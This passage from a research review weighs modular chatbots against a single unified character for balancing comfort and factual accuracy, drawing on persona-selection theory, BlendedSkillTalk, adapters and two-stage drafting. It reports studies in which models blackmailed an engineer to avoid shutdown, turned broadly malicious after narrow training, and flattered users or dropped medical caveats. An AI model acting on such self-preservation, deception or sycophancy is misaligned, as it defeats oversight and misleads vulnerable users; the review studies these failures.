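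Without some such correction, a separate comforting module may be the most sycophantic part of the system. Drexler himself warned that AI services would have enormous scope to "please the people they harm", and that competition for users would reward appealing advice over good advice. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told *Scientific American* that companies build existing chatbots to keep people on the platform by being "unconditionally validating and reinforcing, almost to the point of sycophancy" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2025). Rewards for accuracy help counteract this in a general model, but a module trained only to comfort would not receive them.

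### The case for one character

The opposing case starts from a theory of what training changes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a language model as something like an author. The model learns to imitate an enormous range of characters as it learns to predict human writing. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to.

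On this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training a model to give reply y to message x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x, including in other situations. Marks and colleagues use this to explain surprising experiments on emergent misalignment. Models that learned to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm humans. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can likewise produce harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Someone who knowingly gives bad medical answers is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so the model learns to behave that way too.

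Training a model to tell small lies should also make it less truthful elsewhere. Marks and colleagues consider a model that must keep its instructions secret. They predict that training it to say it doesn't know the instructions will make the Assistant more willing to lie, while training it to say it can't reveal them avoids the problem. By the same reasoning, training a comforting model to tell grieving users kind falsehoods may make it less truthful about everything else.

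Supporters of separate models can cite this as a reason to keep training for comfort out of the weights of the model used for science. Marks and colleagues conclude instead that developers should choose training examples that a good character would produce. A kind person with sound judgement can comfort a frightened friend and still tell them to call an ambulance. If the examples show such a person, training for comfort need not teach the model to flatter.

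The context of a training example also affects what a model learns from it. When researchers changed the programming requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious, because writing it was now just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for it. A developer might similarly mark some training conversations to show that the user has asked only to be heard. The model could then learn a gentler manner for those conversations without becoming evasive elsewhere. The paper doesn't test this for comfort, but the coding result shows that context can limit how far a behaviour spreads within one set of weights.

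The paper also describes a risk of relying on a single character. It cites experiments in which emotional conversations pushed models away from their usual Assistant behaviour, as measured by their internal activity. The character may therefore be least stable with the users who most need comfort.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. Unusual training could produce goals that belong to no character, and they think the theory could become less useful as developers do more training after the initial stage.

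### How far good training carries

Anthropic follows the unified-character approach. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a document of more than 20,000 words on Claude's values, character and ethical framework. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution is meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. It therefore explains the reasons for good behaviour, where the earlier version listed principles, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the constitution in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, as Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's personality, discusses in a podcast episode, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

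The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, it did so in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

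The researchers then trained the model on ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour.

The training data taught advice, a skill that a developer might put in its own module. In a general model, learning to advise well also improved the model's conduct when it was acting alone. If only the advice module had received that training, the rest of the system would have missed the benefit. A developer could give the same data to every module, but sharing more training would make the modules less independent of one another.

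In one test, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They took this as a sign that the model was drifting from the character that safety training had shaped. A comforting module with its own name and personality might similarly lose some of the effect of that training, even if it runs on the same weights.

None of these tests measured comfort or factual accuracy, and the same work contains examples of training that didn't carry over. Anthropic had trained the earlier Claude 4 models to be harmless mostly in conversation, and this training didn't transfer to tasks where they used software tools. Training directly on blackmail-like scenarios improved scores on similar tests but not on separate audits. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning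 could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character. After training on documents about the constitution, it described its own beliefs differently from Claude's, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that their tests cover only some of the ways a model can fail. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is honest with scientists will be equally honest with a lonely user, and has to test both.

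Poor generalisation also weakens the case for separation. If training for comfort mostly affects emotional conversations, it does less harm to scientific ones, and there is less reason to put it in a separate model. Separation is therefore most useful when bad habits spread easily, while a unified character benefits most from good habits spreading. The experiments with insecure code and ethical advice show that both kinds of habit can spread in the same kind of model.

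### Responsibility for the whole reply

Narrow rewards are easier to inspect. An auditor who knows that a comforting module's only reward is the user's rating can predict that it will flatter people and test for that. Flattery is harder to trace to its source in a general model trained on dozens of rewards.

But a system can mislead a user even when every part of it is honest. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate a lying version of Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the user still gets a false impression.

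A modular assistant could do this with separate models. In the chest-pain example, a comforting module that isn't meant to handle medical questions might reply only that stress can feel frightening and that the feeling will pass. The user takes this as medical advice because they see a single assistant. The comforting module gets a good rating, and an audit of the medical module finds nothing wrong because the question was never sent to it.

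Marks and colleagues also describe how a reward for engagement could produce a mechanism that picks whichever character a user finds most engaging, although none of the characters has that aim. A router trained on user satisfaction could similarly send people to the comforting module because they like it, and inspecting the modules one by one would not reveal the problem. Drexler warned more generally that connected services could develop unintended behaviour that belongs to none of them. Someone therefore needs to test a modular system's complete replies and take responsibility for its failures, just as with a general model.

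A compromise would be to train the character first, with every module getting the same training in honesty and judgement, and then give each module its own reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They did not test whether the character would last through thousands of rewards for making people feel better.

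## Three single-skill chatbots and a classifier: BlendedSkillTalk

In 2020, Smith and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested how much splitting a chatbot by skill helps or hurts in practice. They trained three chatbots on one skill each and joined them with a classifier that picked one to reply at every turn. They then compared this system with a single model trained on all three skills. The chatbots are primitive by 2026 standards, but the comparison is unusually clean because every design started from the same network and used the same three sets of conversations.

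### Three skills and a blended test

The skills were talking about oneself, being knowledgeable and showing empathy, and each had its own dataset of conversations between crowdworkers. In ConvAI2 (about 140,000 messages), pairs of workers got to know each other while playing short personas with lines such as "I have a pet hamster". In Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000 messages), they discussed one of about 1,250 topics using Wikipedia articles. In EmpatheticDialogues (50,000 messages), one worker described an emotional situation and the other responded with sympathy.

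To test the skills together, Smith and colleagues collected a fourth dataset, BlendedSkillTalk, with 6,808 conversations in which workers used whichever skill seemed appropriate. In one conversation, two people discuss video games as an art form, then a game that kept someone's son calm, then a pair of cat-eye glasses. One of the two speakers saw three suggested replies at each turn, one from each single-skill chatbot, and used a suggestion about a fifth of the time. Any bias this introduced into the test probably favoured the single-skill models, because some of the "correct" replies had started as their suggestions.

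The underlying network had 256 million weights and replied by choosing from a stored set of human-written messages. After training on Reddit discussions, it could score each message against the conversation so far and return the best fit. The automatic test gave the model a conversation and a list of candidate replies (20 for ConvAI2, 100 for the other two single-skill tests) and measured the percentage of turns on which it ranked the real reply first. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise a fitting reply, but not that the reply is true.

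### The designs

Smith and colleagues made each specialist by fine-tuning the network on one of the three datasets. As a baseline, they built a system that chose one specialist at random for each reply.

In the modular system, a classifier built on BERT, a small language model, picked a skill at each turn, and the matching specialist replied. The researchers trained the classifier to recognise which dataset a message came from. They removed messages that appeared in more than one dataset, gave the three datasets equal weight, and deleted the personas and topics so that the classifier couldn't use them to identify the dataset. A developer could build such a system from specialists that other people had already released and train only the classifier.

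The general model was the same network fine-tuned on all three datasets at once, so it was no bigger than one specialist. Smith and colleagues then trained another version of it on the blended conversations.

The table gives the main results from Smith and colleagues. The "matched specialists" row shows how a perfect router would have done on the single-skill tests.

| Design | Single-skill tests | Same tests, mixed candidates | Blended conversations | Overall human rating (1 to 5) |
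|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched specialists | 82.1 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Random specialist | 69.0 | – | 71.2 | 2.7 |
| Classifier and specialists | 79.4 | 74.3 | 71.9 | 3.5 |
| General model | 81.6 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 3.4 |
| General model with blended training | – | – | 83.8 | 3.6 |

### How good was the classifier?

The specialists were strong on their own tests and much weaker elsewhere. For example, the personal-talk model scored 89.4 on ConvAI2 but only 42.6 on EmpatheticDialogues, where the empathy model scored 65.1. Choosing the right specialist therefore mattered a great deal. The share of the gap between random and perfect choice that the classifier recovered is

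(79.4 − 69.0) / (82.1 − 69.0) = 10.4 / 13.1 ≈ 79%.

The classifier did best on empathy, where it closed 87% of the gap, compared with 78% on knowledge and 74% on personal talk. Emotional messages may be easier to recognise than the other two kinds.

On average, a specialist scored 61.7 on the tests for the other two skills. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly, its score of 79.4 corresponds to choosing the right specialist about 87% of the time. This is higher than the 79% of the gap it recovered because random choice is already right for a third of messages. By the break-even formula in the first section, the classifier would have needed to be right about 98% of the time to match the general model. The threshold is so high because training all three skills in the same weights lowered the general model's average score by only half a point. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the general model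 beat the specialist by a point.

These conditions also favoured the classifier. Every test conversation came from one of the three datasets it had learned to tell apart, so there was always one correct chatbot to choose.

Smith and colleagues made the single-skill tests harder by adding replies from the other two datasets, which tripled the number of candidates. The specialists' scores fell by 5.3 points on average and the general model's by only 2.1, which put the general model ahead of the matching specialist on all three tests. Even a router that always picked the right specialist would have scored lower than the general model. The specialists probably did worse because each was fine-tuned on only one style of conversation and had little training in rejecting plausible replies in other styles.

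### Blended conversations

On the blended conversations, the general model scored 80.1 without further training. The classifier system scored 71.9, less than a point better than choosing a specialist at random. The personal-talk specialist alone scored 76.8, so using it for every turn would have scored higher than routing.

One reason may be that the classifier had learned which dataset a message resembled, which is a weak guide to the skill the next reply needs. According to the researchers' own classifier, speakers stayed in the mode of the previous message only 46% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The other reason is probably the personas. Every blended conversation came with them, but only the personal-talk specialist had learned to use them, which is how Smith and colleagues explain its high score. The system lost this advantage whenever the classifier chose a different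 specialist.

The 8-point difference overstates the benefit of sharing weights, because the general model's training also prepared it for the format of the blended test. The researchers had added a persona and a topic to every conversation in its training data (for reasons explained below), while two of the three specialists had not been trained with personas.

Training on the blended conversations raised the general model's score to 83.8 and the three specialists' scores to between 79.4 and 81.7. Smith and colleagues did not recombine the retrained specialists with the classifier, so there is no modular score to compare with the 83.8.

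### What people thought

The difference almost disappeared when people talked to the chatbots. Smith and colleagues collected at least 100 conversations for each design and asked the workers how much they would like to have a long conversation with that partner. The classifier system averaged 3.5, the general model 3.4 and the model with blended training 3.6. With margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3, these differences are too small to rank the three designs. Routing by the classifier did help, since random choice among the same specialists averaged only 2.7 and no specialist alone averaged more than 3.0.

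The automatic test did not show this benefit, probably because it counts only the reply a particular person gave as correct, while a rater can like any sensible reply. The practical difference for a developer in 2020 was that the general model had less than a third as many weights as the classifier system.

Neither measure provides much evidence about reliability as defined in the first section. Raters scored how knowledgeable each chatbot seemed, and gave the empathy specialist 3.4, slightly more than the 3.3 they gave the specialist trained on Wikipedia discussions. The researchers did not check the chatbots' factual claims or count serious failures in the conversations.

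### Routing inside a general model

A general model has no separate router, but it still has to choose a skill that suits each message. This choice is usually hidden, but Smith and colleagues could observe it in the Facebook study because every reply was a stored message from a known dataset, so they could count how many replies came from each one.

In its first test on blended conversations, the general model took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2, 24.2% from EmpatheticDialogues and only 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. It talked about itself far too much because, in its training data, personal talk had nearly always followed when a conversation started with a persona. The blended conversations all had personas, so the model kept choosing personal talk whatever the other person said.

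The researchers corrected this by adding personas and topics to the training conversations that lacked them, so that neither was a clue to the skill. The shares became 38.9% for personal talk, 31.6% for empathy and 29.4% for knowledge. A developer could easily miss such a bias on the single-skill tests, because a persona does signal personal talk in those tests.

A current assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If sad messages in its training data are nearly always followed by comfort, it may comfort a sad user who has asked about a drug dose. Shi and colleagues saw this in Llama-8B, which sometimes answered emotional medical questions by pointing to crisis support. An explicit router leaves a record of its choices, but a model that writes its own sentences doesn't label them by dataset, so the fault is harder to find.

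Choosing among skills may also become harder as their number grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports experiments in which a single language model picked from a library of skills. Its accuracy held up to a certain library size, then fell sharply. This limit is more of a concern for assistants with large collections of tools and procedures than for one that only has to comfort, inform and advise.

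### From stored replies to written ones

A model that returns stored messages can combine skills over a conversation, but it can do so within one reply only if a person happened to write a message that combines them. The Facebook comparison therefore probably understates what a general model that writes its own text can do with a message like the chest-pain example.

Facebook's researchers continued with a single model. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained text-generating models with up to 9.4 billion weights on all four datasets together. Evaluators who compared conversations preferred even the smallest of these, with 90 million weights, to the 256-million-weight retrieval model 71% of the time. The training also reduced the share of the small model's replies to Reddit prompts that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, from 17.8%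 to 9.5%.

One variant still used a classifier, which decided at each turn whether to look something up in Wikipedia. Evaluators preferred the same model without the lookup. Roller and colleagues think this was partly because the short test conversations seldom needed deep knowledge, and partly because the model used facts unnecessarily or incorrectly. They also noticed that their models tended to claim to have whatever the user had just mentioned, such as a pet dog or a favourite band, an early and harmless behaviour similar to sycophancy.

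In *BotsTalk* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), specialists for the same three skills talked to each other to produce 300,000 blended conversations for training a single model. Each specialist was given only the background for its own skill, such as a persona or a topic. An automatic checker flagged about half of their draft messages as contradicting some part of the background, and about 70% of the flagged messages conflicted with information that the specialist had not been given. Some of these flags will have been false alarms, since the checker was about 91% accurate on its own benchmark. Still, a modular assistant can fail in this way even when its router works perfectly, because a comforting module that is never given the user's medical details may contradict them. Giving every module the whole conversation should remove much of the problem.

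The single model trained on these conversations scored 80.7 on the blended test, while the three specialists scored between 66.0 and 75.9. On each single-skill test, it came within about 2 points of that skill's specialist. A version that generates replies instead of picking stored ones also did better than its single-skill counterparts on the blended test.

None of this work tested the conflict between comforting users and telling them the truth. In the Facebook study, no chatbot had to correct a user's false belief, and a model could learn to sympathise without learning to agree. The small loss in performance from sharing weights among these three skills is therefore weak evidence about skills that conflict, as warmth and accuracy did in the Oxford experiments.

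### The same question with newer models

The closest recent counterpart is *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026), from the business-phone company Dialpad. It compared specialist versions with a general version of each of thirteen text-generating models, which had 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The skills were eight customer-support tasks, such as recognising what a customer wants, answering questions and summarising calls. On the four public tasks, specialists led by an average of 1.2 points out of 100. On the four tasks from Dialpad's own calls, the two designs were within 2.5 points of each other for twelve of the thirteen models, and specialists led by 6.5 points for the other, a small Qwen model. Neither design did consistently better as model size increased.

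Specialists again scored much worse outside their own task. With Qwen3-8B, the specialist for chatbot replies scored 18.1 on question answering, compared with 39.6 for the question-answering specialist and 49.0 for the original model before fine-tuning. On summarising dialogues it scored 14.4, compared with 53.0 for the summarising specialist. Using the wrong specialist in these two cases lowered scores by 30 points on average, while Qwen3-8B's specialists led its general model by only half a point on the public tasks. If other routing mistakes lower scores by about as much, a router that misdirects 2% of requests cancels that advantage. The threshold was close to this in the Facebook study, which was done six years earlier with models several generations older.

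Laskar and colleagues also found that averaging a specialist's weights with those of the original model made routing mistakes less serious and took little compute. For models of at least 4 billion weights, averaging lowered scores on the specialist's own task by at most 2.6 points, averaged over a group of tasks, and raised its scores on other tasks by 7 to 16 points. Adding skills one after another worked badly. When they trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on four tasks in sequence, its accuracy at recognising customers' intentions fell from 99.5% to 25.9%. With an adapter, it fell only to 78.6%. Adding comfort training to a finished model is also training in sequence, so the model may lose more of its earlier skills than if it were trained on everything together.

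These tasks have little to do with emotion, and the scores for written answers mostly measured word overlap with a reference. A comparison that did involve comfort provides much weaker evidence. Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, gave 50 counselling prompts to two general models and two mental-health specialists. The best general model scored 3.72 out of 5 for empathy and the best specialist scored 3.26. But the specialists were built on an older model, and the winning model was also the judge, so the result can't show that specialisation caused the difference.

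Routers have improved less than the models they choose between. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best five scored almost the same, and even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. Most had learned which models are good on average but could not predict which would succeed on a particular question. Using ten times as much training data and larger, more fully trained text encoders raised scores by only 1.24 points on average.

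Routing by skill may be easier than this. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The best single model failed on 29 questions that at least one other model reliably answered. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29. Lee built the table from the same questions used to score it, so it would do worse on new ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the possible gain from routing comes from simple distinctions like those the Facebook classifier made.

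That classifier also chose each reply without accounting for its effect on later turns. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, point out that each reply changes what the user says next, so the best choice for one turn can be a poor choice for the whole conversation. They simulated a user's conversations with different sequences of models, then trained a router to imitate the sequences that met most of the user's needs. In general chat, customer service and medical consultation, the router completed more tasks than the best single model and than routers that looked only one turn ahead. It chose among general models and the users were simulated, but the result shows that a router trained on the outcomes of whole conversations can beat a single model.

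## Empathy as a separate component: adapters and two-stage drafting

The Facebook system kept a separate model for each skill. Two later designs use one underlying model and separate only the empathy. In one, developers train adapters that change the model's manner in particular kinds of conversation. In the other, the model drafts the facts first and adjusts the tone afterwards. Both need far fewer resources than several full models, and a developer can replace the empathetic part without changing the rest. Whether they are more reliable depends largely on how adding empathy affects the facts in a reply.

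### How an adapter changes a fixed model

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of weights. Each matrix W₀ turns a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, into another list h = W₀x. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a kind of adapter that leaves W₀ fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B:

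h = W₀x + BAx

A compresses x into a list of r numbers, and B expands that list to the length of h. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex a change the adapter can make. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior when training begins.

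To change skills, a developer subtracts the current adapter's product, BA, from the weights and adds the product from another adapter. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

The formula also shows why an adapter doesn't protect accuracy. While the adapter is switched on, the model adds BAx for every message, including medical questions. W₀ still holds the original knowledge, but the answer depends on the sum of W₀x and BAx. This is how the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained with adapters could make more mistakes even though their original weights never changed.

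### Adapter-Bot

In *The Adapter-Bot*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied an older kind of adapter to conversational skills. They started with DialoGPT, a model with 345 million weights trained on Reddit conversations. They left its weights unchanged and trained separate adapters for skills such as showing empathy, discussing Wikipedia topics and recommending films. Each adapter was a set of small networks, one after each layer of the model, and added 2.8% to the model's size. A classifier like the one in the Facebook study chose the adapter, or users could choose one themselves.

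Madotto and colleagues compared Adapter-Bot with other models using automatic measures such as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real reply better. On empathetic conversations, Adapter-Bot's perplexity was 12.2, compared with 11.4 for a model trained on many tasks at once. On Wikipedia conversations, Adapter-Bot scored 9.0 with the relevant text and 19.5 without it. Its performance on factual conversations therefore depended heavily on the text it received, which is a reason to give an empathetic module the same sources as a factual one. These measures don't show whether a reply is true, and the models differed in more than how their skills were divided.

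### Microsoft's empathetic adapters

In *From Measurement to Expertise* (November 2025), Shayegani, Suh and colleagues at Microsoft used adapters to adjust the kind and amount of empathy to the situation. They started from 672 conversations across eight kinds of task, including distressing situations, career problems, writing and learning a skill.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected the conversations from employees of a large technology company. Over about four weeks, each participant had at least five conversations with one of four assistants, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Before each conversation, participants rated how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). Afterwards, they rated the empathy of every reply from 1 to 5, overall and on seven dimensions, such as whether the assistant understood their feelings and whether it remembered earlier details.

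People wanted much more empathy in distressing situations than when learning a skill. Perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction at 0.64 (Shayegani and colleagues). The existing assistants already did fairly well, with 604 of the 672 conversations receiving an average rating of good or very good. But conversations with even one poor reply were rated substantially lower overall (Suh and colleagues), so consistency mattered to these users.

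Shayegani and colleagues grouped the eight tasks by similar needs into four clusters and generated more conversations for each cluster. GPT-4o wrote the opening messages, and Llama-3-8B wrote both sides of the rest of the conversation, up to ten turns. GPT-4o then wrote new assistant replies for the real and synthetic conversations, following instructions on the kind of empathy that suited each cluster. Its input included all the user's messages but none of the original replies. The researchers also had it write deliberately unempathetic versions for comparison.

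Hiding the original replies stopped GPT-4o from copying their tone, but it also meant that the new replies, unlike the Oxford rewrites, did not have to keep the same facts. The Microsoft adapters therefore learned new content as well as a new tone. The new content may have been better, because GPT-4o is a stronger model than the ones the researchers adapted, but some of the instructions were risky. For distressing situations, including cancer diagnoses, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to maximise the user's satisfaction and suggested saying that things are "not as bad as they think". A model trained on such replies may learn to reassure people whether or not the facts justify it.

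The researchers trained a rank-32 adapter for each cluster, on both Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights). They compared each adapted model with the unchanged model, alone or with a prompt describing the desired empathy. For distressing situations, Llama-3-8B scored 0.27 out of 1 unchanged, 0.66 with the prompt and 0.87 with the adapter, according to a scoring model they had trained. GPT-4o, the second judge, gave the three versions 0.42, 0.51 and 0.71. The adapter ranked first and the prompt second in all four clusters, for both models and both judges.

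The adapted models' empathy scores also changed least over two, six and ten turns, while the prompt gradually lost its effect, especially on Phi-3-mini. Shayegani and colleagues think this was partly because the prompts were long and had less influence as the conversation grew. This is some evidence that training makes a small model's behaviour more consistent than instructions do.

### What the 72.66% measures

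The study's main figure is a 72.66% reduction in the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they received. The average gap fell from 0.49 to 0.12 after rounding, a reduction of about 76%, so 72.66% is probably an average of the reductions for individual tasks.

No new participants talked to the adapted models. The original gap seems to rest on people's ratings of the earlier assistants, while the gap after adaptation rests on a scoring model's estimates. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's real ratings and an average error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap is on the same scale, that error is about as large as the gap that remained. The result also depends on how the researchers matched the three-point scale for desired empathy to the five-point scale for perceived empathy.

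The comparison with prompting has a related weakness. The researchers trained the adapters to imitate GPT-4o's empathetic replies and trained the scoring models for each cluster to prefer those replies to the originals. A high score therefore shows that an adapter learned the intended style, but not that users would feel better understood. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs testing with people.

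The measures assessed only empathy, not whether an adapter had made the medical content of a reply worse. This omission is serious because these adapters shape the whole reply, including its facts.

The study also did not compare the four adapters with a single adapter trained on all four clusters. The unchanged model was the same size but had received no empathy training. The results therefore favour training over prompting, but they do not show that separate training is better than joint training. The researchers tested each adapter on its own cluster without a router, so the results do not reflect routing errors. They suggest blending several adapters as a conversation changes, which is similar to merging whole expert models but on a smaller scale.

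### Drafting the facts before the tone

Two-stage drafting splits the work on a single reply. *Decoupled Dual-Stage Generation to Balance Factuality and Empathy in Customer-Support Dialogue Systems* (Kim, Choi and Huang, 2026) tests it for a robot that guides visitors at ETRI, a South Korean research institute.

The system first summarises what the user wants and classifies the request as one for a fact check, reasoning, an opinion or emotional support. It then decides whether to search ETRI's documents. If it searches, it uses the three most relevant passages to draft a factual answer. In the second stage, the model identifies the user's emotion, its intensity and how much empathy the reply needs. It then rewrites the draft to match, with instructions to keep all the information, and reviews the result.

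One model performs all these steps. The researchers trained only the part that interprets the request, by having it imitate GPT-4o. The tone stage is a role prompt, so this design doesn't separate the weights or rewards for empathy from those for facts.

To test the system, Kim and colleagues built a Korean dataset of 4,513 conversations. GPT-4o generated the first versions, and two experts rewrote them. The test set had 633 cases in which the reference reply was mainly factual and 967 in which it was mainly empathetic. The main tests used Qwen-3 with 4 billion weights and EXAONE-3.5 with 7.8 billion.

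GPT-4o-mini scored the final replies from 1 to 5. "Faithfulness" measured whether a reply agreed with the facts in the reference answer, and "reflection" measured how deeply it responded to the user's feelings. Unlike the Microsoft study, this study therefore measured factual accuracy after the system had added empathy. The table gives Kim and colleagues' scores. The second row shows the system with the request summary and document search but no tone stage.

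| Design | Faithfulness, Qwen-3 | Faithfulness, EXAONE-3.5 | Reflection, Qwen-3 | Reflection, EXAONE-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 3.34 | 3.65 | 2.67 | 2.95 |
| Summary and search only | 3.72 | 3.88 | 2.37 | 2.89 |
| Facts first, then empathy | 3.77 | 3.86 | 2.79 | 3.86 |
| Empathy first, then facts | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2.74 | 3.61 |

Compared with the unchanged model, the facts-first system was more faithful and more reflective. But nearly all the gain in faithfulness came from the summary and search, which a one-stage system could also use. Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the tone stage. Adding that stage made the model more empathetic on average, raising reflection by 0.43 points for Qwen-3 and 0.97 for EXAONE-3.5, while faithfulness hardly changed.

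Empathy results were less consistent on another measure, how well the reply suited the type and strength of the user's emotion. The facts-first system scored slightly below the unchanged model for Qwen-3 and two Llama models, and above it only for EXAONE-3.5. Two human raters scored 400 replies for both kinds of empathy. Their average scores agreed moderately well with GPT-4o-mini's, but they did not check faithfulness.

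Reversing the stages made little difference to accuracy. Putting the facts last raised faithfulness by 0.03 points for Qwen-3 and 0.04 for EXAONE-3.5, but lowered reflection by 0.05 and 0.25. Kim and colleagues conclude that the last stage has the most influence. They suggest putting empathy last for complaints and counselling, and facts last for technical support and regulatory guidance. A medical assistant needs both empathy and facts, and the differences in faithfulness are too small to settle which should come last.

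### Could one stage do as well?

The main test by Kim and colleagues includes one-stage models of equal size, but omits the most important comparison, a model trained on both factual and empathetic cases. They did train such a model in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned Qwen-3 on factual cases, on empathetic cases and on both together. Each specialist improved mainly on its own kind of case, and the jointly trained model was more balanced. However, they compared these models only by how closely their replies resembled the reference replies. The jointly trained model might match the two-stage system in a single step if it had the same document search.

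A simpler alternative is to prompt the model to be warm only where warmth is appropriate. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini. One that asked for warmth everywhere cut the model's score on TriviaQA, the trivia test from the Oxford study, from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional content and directness on facts gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight.

Smaller models may respond less predictably. With Llama-8B, the prompt asking for warmth everywhere raised the score on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered the score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. A prompted tone stage on a small model could be just as erratic, so developers need to test it on the subjects their users will ask about.

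### Where a caveat can disappear

In an example from Shayegani and colleagues, a person with cancer asks how checkpoint inhibitors work. These drugs help the immune system attack tumours. The unchanged model explained the drugs and advised asking a doctor whether they suited the type and stage of the cancer. With the empathy prompt, the model mentioned that some patients do not respond. The adapted model called the treatment promising, spoke of "control and hope" and told the user not to worry. The paper cuts the technical details from all three replies, so the adapted model may have included the caveats there, but the tone of the remaining text had become more optimistic.

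Suppose the same person put the question to a medical version of the ETRI system. A good factual draft might say:

> Checkpoint inhibitors can shrink some tumours, but many patients do not respond. They can also cause serious inflammation in healthy organs. Whether they are an option for you depends on the type and stage of your cancer.

The caveats could be missing before the tone stage begins. The system assigns each request to one type, but this message is both a factual question and a plea for support. If the system classifies it as a plea for support, it may skip the document search, as it did in one example from Kim and colleagues, where a user was anxious about a meeting. The model then has to write the draft from memory. A router that sends each message to only one destination has the same problem, although here a single model performs every step.

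If the draft is complete, the tone stage could turn "many patients do not respond" into "everyone's journey is different". The new sentence isn't false, but it leaves out that the drug may fail. The tone stage could also reduce the warning about inflammation to "your doctors will watch for side effects", which gives the patient no reason to report a new symptom quickly.

The system might not catch either change. In the facts-first order, the tone stage receives the conversation, the summary of the request and the draft, but not the retrieved passages, so it can compare its version with the draft but not with the source. The final review checks whether the reply suits the context, and the softened version does. Putting the facts last should help, because the stage that uses the retrieved passages then writes the final version.

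*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) measured this kind of loss in healthcare replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had edited for empathy. Modest edits preserved more than 90% of the facts. Instructions to show extreme empathy nearly doubled the replies' content and lowered their factual precision by 13 percentage points, with the largest drops in short replies. So part of the danger is that the editor adds claims the original answer did not support.

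Even 90% retention is a low standard for warnings. If every fact were equally likely to be lost, a given caveat would be missing from one edited reply in ten. Caveats may be at greater risk, since they are often the least comforting part of an answer.

Average scores can easily hide such losses. In the ETRI study, the tone stage lowered EXAONE-3.5's faithfulness by only 0.026 points. The average would fall by that much if many replies changed trivially, or if fewer than one in a hundred lost a vital caveat and dropped from 5 to 2 while the rest stayed the same. A developer who cares about rare serious failures has to list the caveats in each draft and check that every one survives.

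A stricter design would let the tone stage add sentences before and after the draft but not edit it. The warning about inflammation would then always reach the patient. But the system would still have to check the added sentences, because a closing line such as "try not to worry about side effects" could persuade the patient to ignore the warning.

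## Health assistants built from specialist models: Polaris and Google's Personal Health Agent

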